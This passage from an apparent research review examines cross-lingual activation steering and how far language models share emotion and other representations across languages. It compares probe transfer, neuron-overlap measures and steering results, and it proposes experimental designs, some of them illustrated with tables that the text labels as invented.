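With $\alpha$ set to 1, $a'$ equals $C_c$, so the method replaces the activation with the English average for whichever class the probe predicted. The model's answer therefore mostly reflects the probe's output. When the probe was right, the four main models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time in languages other than English, so the experiment largely tests whether an English probe works in other languages.

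These are the average accuracies before and after steering, in percent (guessing would give 50%):

| Model | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese | Swahili, Bengali, Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64.9 → 88.7 | 66.0 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.6 → 88.1 | 64.9 → 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5 → 79.1 | 58.8 → 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 → 84.5 | 58.1 → 69.7 |

Before steering, the two groups of languages differed by less than four points. Afterwards, the gap was 15 to 22 points. (The Gemma figures are slightly suspect, because the steered accuracies for Bengali and Telugu are both 72.70%, exactly the unsteered accuracy for English.)

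The English probe clearly works less well in the three low-resource languages, for uncertain reasons. The models may not represent validity in Swahili, or they may represent it along a different direction. Translation errors may also contribute, because GPT-4 translated the test data and a mistranslated "some" or "no" can turn a valid argument into an invalid one. Maraia and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English. Training a probe on Swahili activations would have helped to distinguish between the first two explanations, but they did not do this.

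### Writing sentiment data in 11 languages

In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used steering to generate training data for sentiment classifiers. They asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to write positive and negative reviews in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. They then trained XLM-R on 50 reviews per label and tested it on human-written texts.

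The sentiment came from the prompt, not from the two vectors. One was a language vector, the average activation for a language minus the average for the other ten. The other was a quality vector, the average for human-written texts minus the average for the same texts after a program had translated them into another language and back.

With no examples in the prompt, steering raised the classifiers' sentiment F1 by 1.9 to 4.6 points on average, depending on the model, layer and vector. The largest improvements for Amharic came with Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on its unsteered reviews had an F1 of 53.7, little better than guessing, and steering with the quality vector raised this to 68.7. Five Amharic examples in the prompt raised it to 76.5 without steering. Since the prompt already specified the sentiment, Llama's main difficulty was probably writing useful Amharic reviews.

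It's less clear why the vectors helped. In the Llama models, the language and quality vectors for most languages were nearly opposite, with a cosine close to −1. Yet for Slovenian, adding either vector at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B with the same strength raised sentiment F1 by about 3.4 points. The vectors may therefore help less through their direction than by disturbing the model and making its reviews more varied. The main comparisons are with unsteered text, so they can't rule this out. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

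The improvement also depends on tuning. When Cegin and colleagues used validation data to choose the steering strength for each language and task, early-layer quality steering helped in 98% of cases, averaged over sentiment and topic classification. With one strength for all languages, it helped in 80%.

### Better results with less similarity to English

Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, found improvements when they moved the activations of low-resource languages further from the English ones. We would not expect this if those languages did badly because their activations were already too far from English. The experiments covered reading comprehension, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not emotion.

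They identified neurons that are active in only one language and neurons that several languages share, then changed the balance between them in a few late layers:

$$h' = h \odot (1 - \lambda M_{\text{shared}} + \alpha M_{\text{spec}}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{|M_{\text{spec}}|}{|M_{\text{shared}}|}$$

Each $M$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the neurons in a group, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $\alpha$ sets how much the language-specific neurons change. If a layer had 100 language-specific neurons and 2,000 shared ones, $\lambda$ would be 0.05, so the shared neurons would become 5% weaker.

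On a test that asks for the right ending to a short story, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.0% to 78.1% in Swahili and from 70.0% to 74.9% in Basque, but fell from 79.7% to 79.0% in Telugu. Qwen-2.5-7B improved by 4.3 points in Telugu, 1.8 in Swahili and 0.4 in Basque. Similarity to English generally fell, and the languages' activations formed more clearly separated clusters.

This is good evidence that closer alignment with English isn't necessary for better results. It doesn't show that separation caused the gains, because strengthening language-specific neurons tends to separate languages whether or not the answers improve. Pokharel and colleagues also tested a method that pulls activations towards English, and it did badly in Qwen. But they used one fixed strength, whereas the method's developers tune the strength for each language.

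Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, provide a better test of whether direction matters. Their prompts contained solved maths problems in English followed by a question in another language. They added the difference between the target language's average activation and the English average at one layer. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B in percent:

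| Language | English examples | With a random vector | With the language vector | Target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 56.0 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 66.7 |
| Bengali | 57.1 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| Basque | 32.1 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 52.4 |

In Swahili, the language vector recovered most of the benefit of examples in the same language, so the model had some ability it wasn't using. But a random vector recovered about half of the benefit. The percentages are consistent with a test of 84 questions, in which case the whole Swahili gain comes from eight questions. In Basque, the language vector recovered only about a quarter of the benefit.

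### Possible causes of poor results

Scarce training text is the most obvious cause, and the comparison between Emakhuwa and Portuguese is the best evidence for it. *BRIGHTER* also tests mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on languages for which it had no emotion training data. It scored only 10 to 12 out of 100 in Igbo, Yoruba and Emakhuwa, which were all absent from its pretraining text. Algerian Arabic was absent too, but mDeBERTa scored 36 in it, probably because the pretraining text included plenty of standard Arabic. The amount of training text in related languages therefore also matters.

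Another possible cause is that tokenisers often split words in low-resource languages into many fragments. An early layer may then have no activation that represents the whole word, and averaging over tokens gives more weight to words with many fragments. None of these studies isolates the effect. The Amharic results give reason to doubt that it explains most of the gap. Amharic script is rare in training data, so tokenisers tend to split its words heavily, but the best system scored 0.77 in Amharic and 0.39 in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. A direct test would be to force the tokeniser to split English words into small pieces and measure how much an English emotion probe deteriorates.

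Translation errors in test data can lower scores, while topics and templates that carry over from the source language can make transfer look better than it is. *BRIGHTER* may have this second problem, because some of its Marathi texts are corrected translations of Hindi ones, and systems in the cross-lingual track could train on Marathi before being tested on Hindi. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) leaves out the French and German training texts of XLM-EMO, another emotion dataset, because they are machine translations of Spanish tweets.

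Unreliable labels limit how high any score can be, and most of the low-resource languages had only three annotators per text, compared with five to thirty for English. But the number of annotators explains little of the variation in scores by itself. Tatar, with two per text, had a best score of 0.85, while Swahili, with three, had a best score of 0.39. Muhammad and colleagues also estimated how often two random halves of the annotators would assign the same class. Agreement was above 60% in every language, which means a substantial share of the labels could still be doubtful.

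A model may also represent an emotion well but fail to express it. In *BRIGHTER*, models generally classified the same texts better when the instructions were in English, especially in Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. Since the texts didn't change, the models must have had some trouble understanding the instructions or producing an answer. The Amharic reviews are evidence of a similar problem in writing.

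Results in these languages are mixed. Emotion neurons from Urdu speech, for example, worked well in other languages. Steering results for Hindi stories were weak, but they changed greatly with the training settings.

### Telling a missing representation from an unused one

Three tests together can distinguish between most of these explanations, but none of the steering studies above ran all three. Researchers could use them, for example, to find out why a model is bad at recognising anger, fear, joy and sadness in a particular language.

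Researchers would start with a native probe, trained and tested on human-labelled texts in that language. If it does no better than a simple classifier based on word counts, there is no sign that the model has an emotion representation at that layer. But a probe can also fail because it has too few training examples. The competition has 924 training texts for Sundanese and none for Zulu. For a fair comparison, researchers would also train an English probe on equally few texts and test it in English.

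Next, researchers would apply an English probe to the same texts, once on the original activations and once after subtracting each language's average activation. If the native probe works and the English one doesn't, the model represents emotion differently in the two languages. If the English probe works after the averages are subtracted, the difference is mostly a constant offset.

The last test is to steer the model with the native vector and with the English vector, using several strengths and a random vector of the same length as a control. The measures of success should be how often the model names the target emotion when it can answer with an English label, and how often native readers find that emotion in text the model writes.

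The following numbers are invented. Guessing would give 25%, and the steering columns show the change in percentage points beyond the effect of a random vector:

| Language | Native probe | English probe | English probe, averages subtracted | Labels, native vector | Labels, English vector | Writing, native vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 27% | 28% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 76% | 34% | 72% | +30 | +27 | +25 |
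| C | 76% | 33% | 36% | +30 | +3 | +25 |
| D | 76% | 70% | 72% | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| E | 76% | 70% | 72% | +30 | +27 | +3 |

In language A, the representation is missing or too weak to find. Language B shares its emotion directions with English but has an offset that causes errors in the English probe. The model uses a representation in language C, but it lies along different directions, so English tools won't work. In language D, the emotion information is easy to decode but adding it changes nothing, which suggests the model doesn't use it at this layer. In language E, the representation is shared and affects the model's labels, but the model can't write well enough to express the emotion.

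Real results would be harder to interpret. A nonlinear representation could look like A, and poor labels could make any language look like A. A vector added at the wrong layer could make E or B look like D, so researchers would need to repeat the tests at several layers.

The Emakhuwa data would help test whether unreliable labels explain a probe's failure. If a Portuguese probe worked on the original texts but an Emakhuwa probe failed on the translations, unreliable labels would be an unlikely cause, because both sets appear to have the same labels.

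## Why the experiments seem to disagree

Xue and colleagues found cosine similarities of up to 0.96 between vectors from different languages, but Zhao and colleagues found that the emotion neurons of two languages usually have a Jaccard index below 0.10. Both results can be right, because two vectors can point in similar directions and still have few top neurons in common. The studies also use different texts, prompts and baselines, and some of these choices increase the apparent sharing while others reduce it.

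| Study | Model | Languages | Comparison | Intervention | Sharing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichman and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B, OLMo 2, Ministral 8B | English and five others | Emotion centroids and a subspace | Trained steering module | Centroid cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B | English, Chinese | Sparse features | Steering, with no clear test across languages | Jaccard index of 0.14 to 0.54 |
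| Singh and colleagues | XLM-R, fine-tuned in English | Arabic, Dutch, Japanese, Slovenian | Neuron profiles | None | Correlations of 0.77 to 0.94, but 15% polyglot neurons |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four speech models | Twelve | Top 0.5% of neurons | Switching neurons off or strengthening them | Jaccard index mostly below 0.10, but effects in unseen languages |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B | Five | Task vectors | Adding the vector | Cosines of 0.85 to 0.96 |
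| Laurent and colleagues | Three small base models | English and at least ten others | Valence vectors | Adding the vector | In Gemma, 95% success in English and 78% in Estonian with an English vector |
| Liu and colleagues | Four models | Six | Vectors for figures of speech | Adding the vector or parts of it | Gain of 10.2 points from other languages' mean, 8.9 from a language's own vector |
| Havaldar and colleagues | XLM-R | English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese | Distances between emotion words | None | Correlations with English of 0.44 to 0.63 |

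Results depend on the measure even when the model and the texts stay the same. Singh and colleagues' high correlations and their low share of polyglot neurons come from the same activations. In the base version of Llama, Reichman and colleagues measured a mean stress (mismatch between distances) of 0.17 on the full activations and 0.35 after projecting them onto 50 directions. Probe accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39.

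### A model in which 60% is shared

A simple model shows how large these effects can be. Suppose each language's vector for anger has length 1 and consists of a shared component and a language-specific remainder. The shared component has 60% of the squared length and the remainder has 40%:

$$v_L = \sqrt{0.6}\,s + \sqrt{0.4}\,r_L$$

Here $s$ and every $r_L$ have length 1, and all of them are at right angles to one another. For two languages, every product except the one between the shared components is zero:

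$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = 0.6\,(s\cdot s) + 0.4\,(r_1\cdot r_2) = 0.6 + 0 = 0.60$$

Now take the average $m$ of the vectors of eight languages. The shared component stays as it is, but the remainders point in different directions and largely cancel:

$$m = \sqrt{0.6}\,s + \frac{\sqrt{0.4}}{8}\sum_{L=1}^{8} r_L, \qquad \|m\|^2 = 0.6 + \frac{8\times0.4}{64} = 0.65$$

The product of $m$ with the vector of a ninth language is still 0.6, because the ninth remainder is at right angles to everything in $m$. The cosine is therefore

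$$\cos(m, v_9) = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.65}} \approx 0.74$$

Adding more languages would bring little further improvement, since the cosine can't exceed $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77.

### Why pooled vectors transfer better

How well vectors from eight languages steer a ninth depends on what the later layers respond to. If they respond to the ninth language's own vector, a vector of the same length from one other language has 60% of the native vector's effect, and the average of all eight has 74%. If they respond only to the shared component, a vector from any one language has the same effect as the native vector, and the average has a 24% larger effect. Liu and colleagues' results for English, Spanish and German resemble the second case. In Chinese and Italian, the part of the vector outside the shared component also had a sizeable effect.

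Zhao and colleagues provide direct evidence that pooling works by isolating the shared component. They estimated the part of each neuron's response that is the same in all languages and selected the top neurons by that part alone. In the two models with complete data, these neurons were almost the same as those selected by pooling all the clips, with a Jaccard index of 0.98. In the other two models, which had too few correct answers for some emotions, the indices were 0.41 and 0.63.

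Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) found a similar result outside emotion in *SteerEval*, where they steered models that judge the quality of summaries. In Aya Expanse 8B, scores from one of their two methods had a correlation of 0.181 with human ratings in Vietnamese. A Vietnamese vector raised the correlation to 0.185, and an average of vectors from five languages raised it to 0.188. These gains are tiny, but the average did slightly better even though the researchers had tuned the layer and strength only for the single-language vectors.

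### Why top neurons overlap so little

Treat each coordinate of the anger vectors as one neuron's preference for anger, and suppose that these preferences follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.60 between two languages, the overlap depends almost entirely on how many neurons one keeps:

| Neurons kept | Share of each set in common | Jaccard index | Index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
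| Top 0.5% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| Top 10% | 39% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Top 50% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.33 |

When a neuron ranks at the very top in one language, its shared component and its remainder are usually both high. Its remainder differs in other languages, so its preference there tends to be less extreme. For example, a neuron whose preference for anger is 3 standard deviations above average in French would typically be 1.8 above average in Hindi. That puts it in the top 4% in Hindi, but the cutoff for the top 0.5% is about 2.6. A study that counts only the top 0.5% would classify the neuron as French-only, even though its preference for anger is well above average in both languages.

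The table also shows why overlaps from different studies aren't directly comparable. In one of Wu and colleagues' settings, the English and Chinese emotion spaces each take up about half of the dictionary and have an index of 0.54. In the speech models, the sets contain 0.5% of the neurons and the index is mostly below 0.10. The same correlation, 0.6, could produce both figures. The two studies may still have found different amounts of sharing, because real scores don't follow a bell curve and many sparse features may never respond to single words.

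Conversely, the same index can indicate very different degrees of sharing. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that Spanish and French share 70 of their 100 most important neurons for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. The index is also 0.54 here, but each set contains only 13% of the neurons. In the bell-curve model, this much overlap would require a correlation of about 0.9.

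Strict cutoffs also increase the benefit of pooling languages. Averaging eight languages, rather than using one, raises the cosine with a ninth by only a quarter, but it raises the overlap in the top 0.5% of neurons by about three quarters, from 15% to 27%. In the speech study, switching off the pooled set of neurons in unseen languages had 1.9 to 2.7 times the effect of switching off an average single-language set. Some of this larger advantage probably comes from noise in the weaker single-language sets.

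### How a cosine can reach 0.95

A cosine can also be much higher than the 0.60 in the model. Suppose both vectors contain an extra component that has nothing to do with the emotion, such as the effect of a prompt template. If it has squared length $k$ and is at right angles to everything else, the cosine becomes

$$\cos = \frac{k + 0.6}{k + 1}$$

With $k = 7$ this is 0.95, so the extra component needs to be only about 2.6 times as long as the emotion vector. The same two languages can therefore have a cosine of 0.95 before centring, a cosine of 0.60 after centring and a Jaccard index of 0.08.

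The 60% is an assumption. The model also treats all languages as equally different, although Spanish and Italian probably share more with each other than either does with Chinese. It is meant to show that the published numbers are possible even if the language models don't differ greatly in how much of their emotion representation is shared across languages.

### What makes sharing look larger

**Uncentred activations.** The extra component above could be the average activation itself, so Ethayarajh's advice to compare every cosine with the average for random words matters here. Centring can also make vectors look falsely similar if it uses the same baseline for every language. Casola and colleagues subtracted each language's average from the English average and found the resulting vectors largely similar. But if English, German and Turkish had orthogonal averages $e$, $g$ and $t$ of equal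 length, $e-g$ and $e-t$ would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain $e$. Emotion vectors would have the same problem if researchers subtracted activations for neutral English text from activations for emotional text in every language.

**Translated text.** Translation copies the accidents of a collection into every language. If the angry stories happen to take place in offices more often than the joyful ones, the anger vector will contain something about offices. Suppose such accidents add a squared length of 0.5 to each vector in the model. With translated texts, the accidents are the same in both languages and count as shared:

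$$\cos = \frac{0.6 + 0.5}{1.5} \approx 0.73$$

With separate collections, the accidental features are unrelated, and the cosine falls to 0.6/1.5, or 0.40, although the languages share 60% in both cases. Riemenschneider and Frank, Havaldar and colleagues, and Laurent and colleagues use translated sentences or word lists in their experiments. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* avoids part of the problem by leaving out translated training texts.

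When the instructions and answers are in English, as in Xue and colleagues' published prompts, vectors from different languages share a template and a set of output words.

**Fine-tuning in English.** Training on English labels may have created part of the similarity that Singh and colleagues found in their classifier.

A powerful probe can learn to do a task by itself instead of finding something the model already represents. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) cites Hewitt and Liang for this point and measures the effect of individual neurons instead. Probes can still be useful with a control, such as training the same probe on shuffled labels.

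### What makes sharing look smaller

Some studies use only one corpus for most languages, so they count differences in genre or recording as differences between languages. The 0.40 in the office example shows how much shared representation this can hide.

A second corpus in each language makes it possible to correct for this. In the example, two English collections share the whole English anger vector but not their accidents, so their cosine is 1/1.5, or 0.67. That is the highest value one could expect between languages. Dividing by it recovers the true figure:

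$$\frac{0.40}{0.67} \approx 0.60$$

If the two languages have different ceilings, the correction is to divide by the square root of the product of their ceilings. None of the emotion studies in the table applies it.

Sampling noise looks like language-specific variation because it differs from one language to the next. Zhao and colleagues estimated that it accounted for 13% to 22% of the apparent language-specific variation in the neurons they studied. It affects the shared component much less, because averaging over eight languages removes most of it. Their correction covers only the noise from having a limited number of speech tokens in each average, and can't remove the effect of having the wrong speakers or only one type of recording.

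**Strict cutoffs and fine divisions.** Researchers can avoid relying on a single cutoff by reporting overlap across a range of them, but overlap also depends on the number of available units. Wu and colleagues found less overlap with a wide sparse-autoencoder dictionary than with a narrow one, and larger models may also divide information more finely. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that languages share more neurons for grammatical categories in the base version of XLM-R than in the large one, and that categories with more possible values are harder to align across languages. If emotions behave similarly, a study with 26 emotions could find less overlap than one with five, even in the same model.

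A study can overestimate sharing because it uses English prompts and underestimate it because it uses different genres. The two errors may not be equal, so they won't necessarily cancel out.

### A test without these faults

A better test would measure how much languages share emotion representations on several kinds of text, then check which parts of the vectors the model uses. It could cover anger, fear, sadness and joy in six languages, such as English, German, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. English would be only one of several source languages.

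Researchers would collect native texts in each language from the same two or more genres, such as personal messages and short fiction, and native readers would label the emotions. A separate parallel set would contain texts originally written in each of the six languages, with human translations into the other five. This would keep the content constant without always using English as the source language.

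Researchers would make emotion vectors separately for each corpus and subtract that corpus's average over the four emotions. Continuing the invented example, they might find these cosines for anger:

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same language, different corpora | 0.67 |
| Different languages, native texts | 0.40 |
| Different languages, parallel texts | 0.73 |
| Different languages, anger and another emotion | −0.13 |

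The ratio of 0.40 to 0.67 gives the best estimate of how much is shared. The difference between 0.73 and 0.40 shows how much the choice of texts affects the result. The last value is slightly negative because the four emotion vectors of each corpus sum to zero. If the vectors have equal length, the average cosine for mismatched emotions is minus one third of the average for matching ones. A value well above this would suggest that the researchers had not removed something common to all the texts.

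Matched controls would show whether the sharing is specific to emotion. Mueller and colleagues used such controls in their search for neurons that affect whether a verb agrees with its subject. They applied the same method to common word pairs and to plausible combinations of nouns and adjectives. In English, the grammar neurons had almost no overlap with those for either control. An untrained network also showed almost no overlap between sets, so the result didn't come from the architecture alone.

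When Mueller and colleagues compared languages, the overlap in neurons was significant in XGLM, a model that generates text, but mostly not in multilingual BERT, an encoder. Even in XGLM, two languages shared no more neurons for the same sentence structure than for different ones. The overlap was therefore evidence that languages share neurons for agreement in general, not for specific structures. The equivalent test for emotions is whether English anger overlaps more with Hindi anger than with Hindi fear. Researchers should also run the same procedure on topics such as food and weather, using the same number of texts and equally common words.

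In the last part of the test, researchers would add the English anger vector while the model writes Hindi and the Hindi vector while it writes English, and do the same for every other pair of languages. They would also add a random vector and a vector for a different emotion for comparison, scale all vectors to the same length, and test several strengths. They should adjust the number of texts used for each language so that all six languages' vectors are equally reliable. If English vectors still worked better in Chinese than Hindi or Arabic vectors did, that would support an English-centred space.

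Researchers could test whether the model needs the shared component by removing it and checking if the model still recognises anger. They would then remove only the Hindi remainder. If recognition got worse in Hindi but not in the other languages, the remainder would contain something the model uses for Hindi, rather than just noise from the Hindi corpora. The model should answer with labels in the language of the text as well as in English, so that the result can't come from a change in how readily it produces one English word.

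Six languages form 30 ordered pairs, so testing four emotions on each pair gives 120 combinations. With 50 texts per combination, the steering part would produce 6,000 texts at each steering strength. Native readers could rate a sample from each language, and an automatic classifier checked against those ratings would score the rest.
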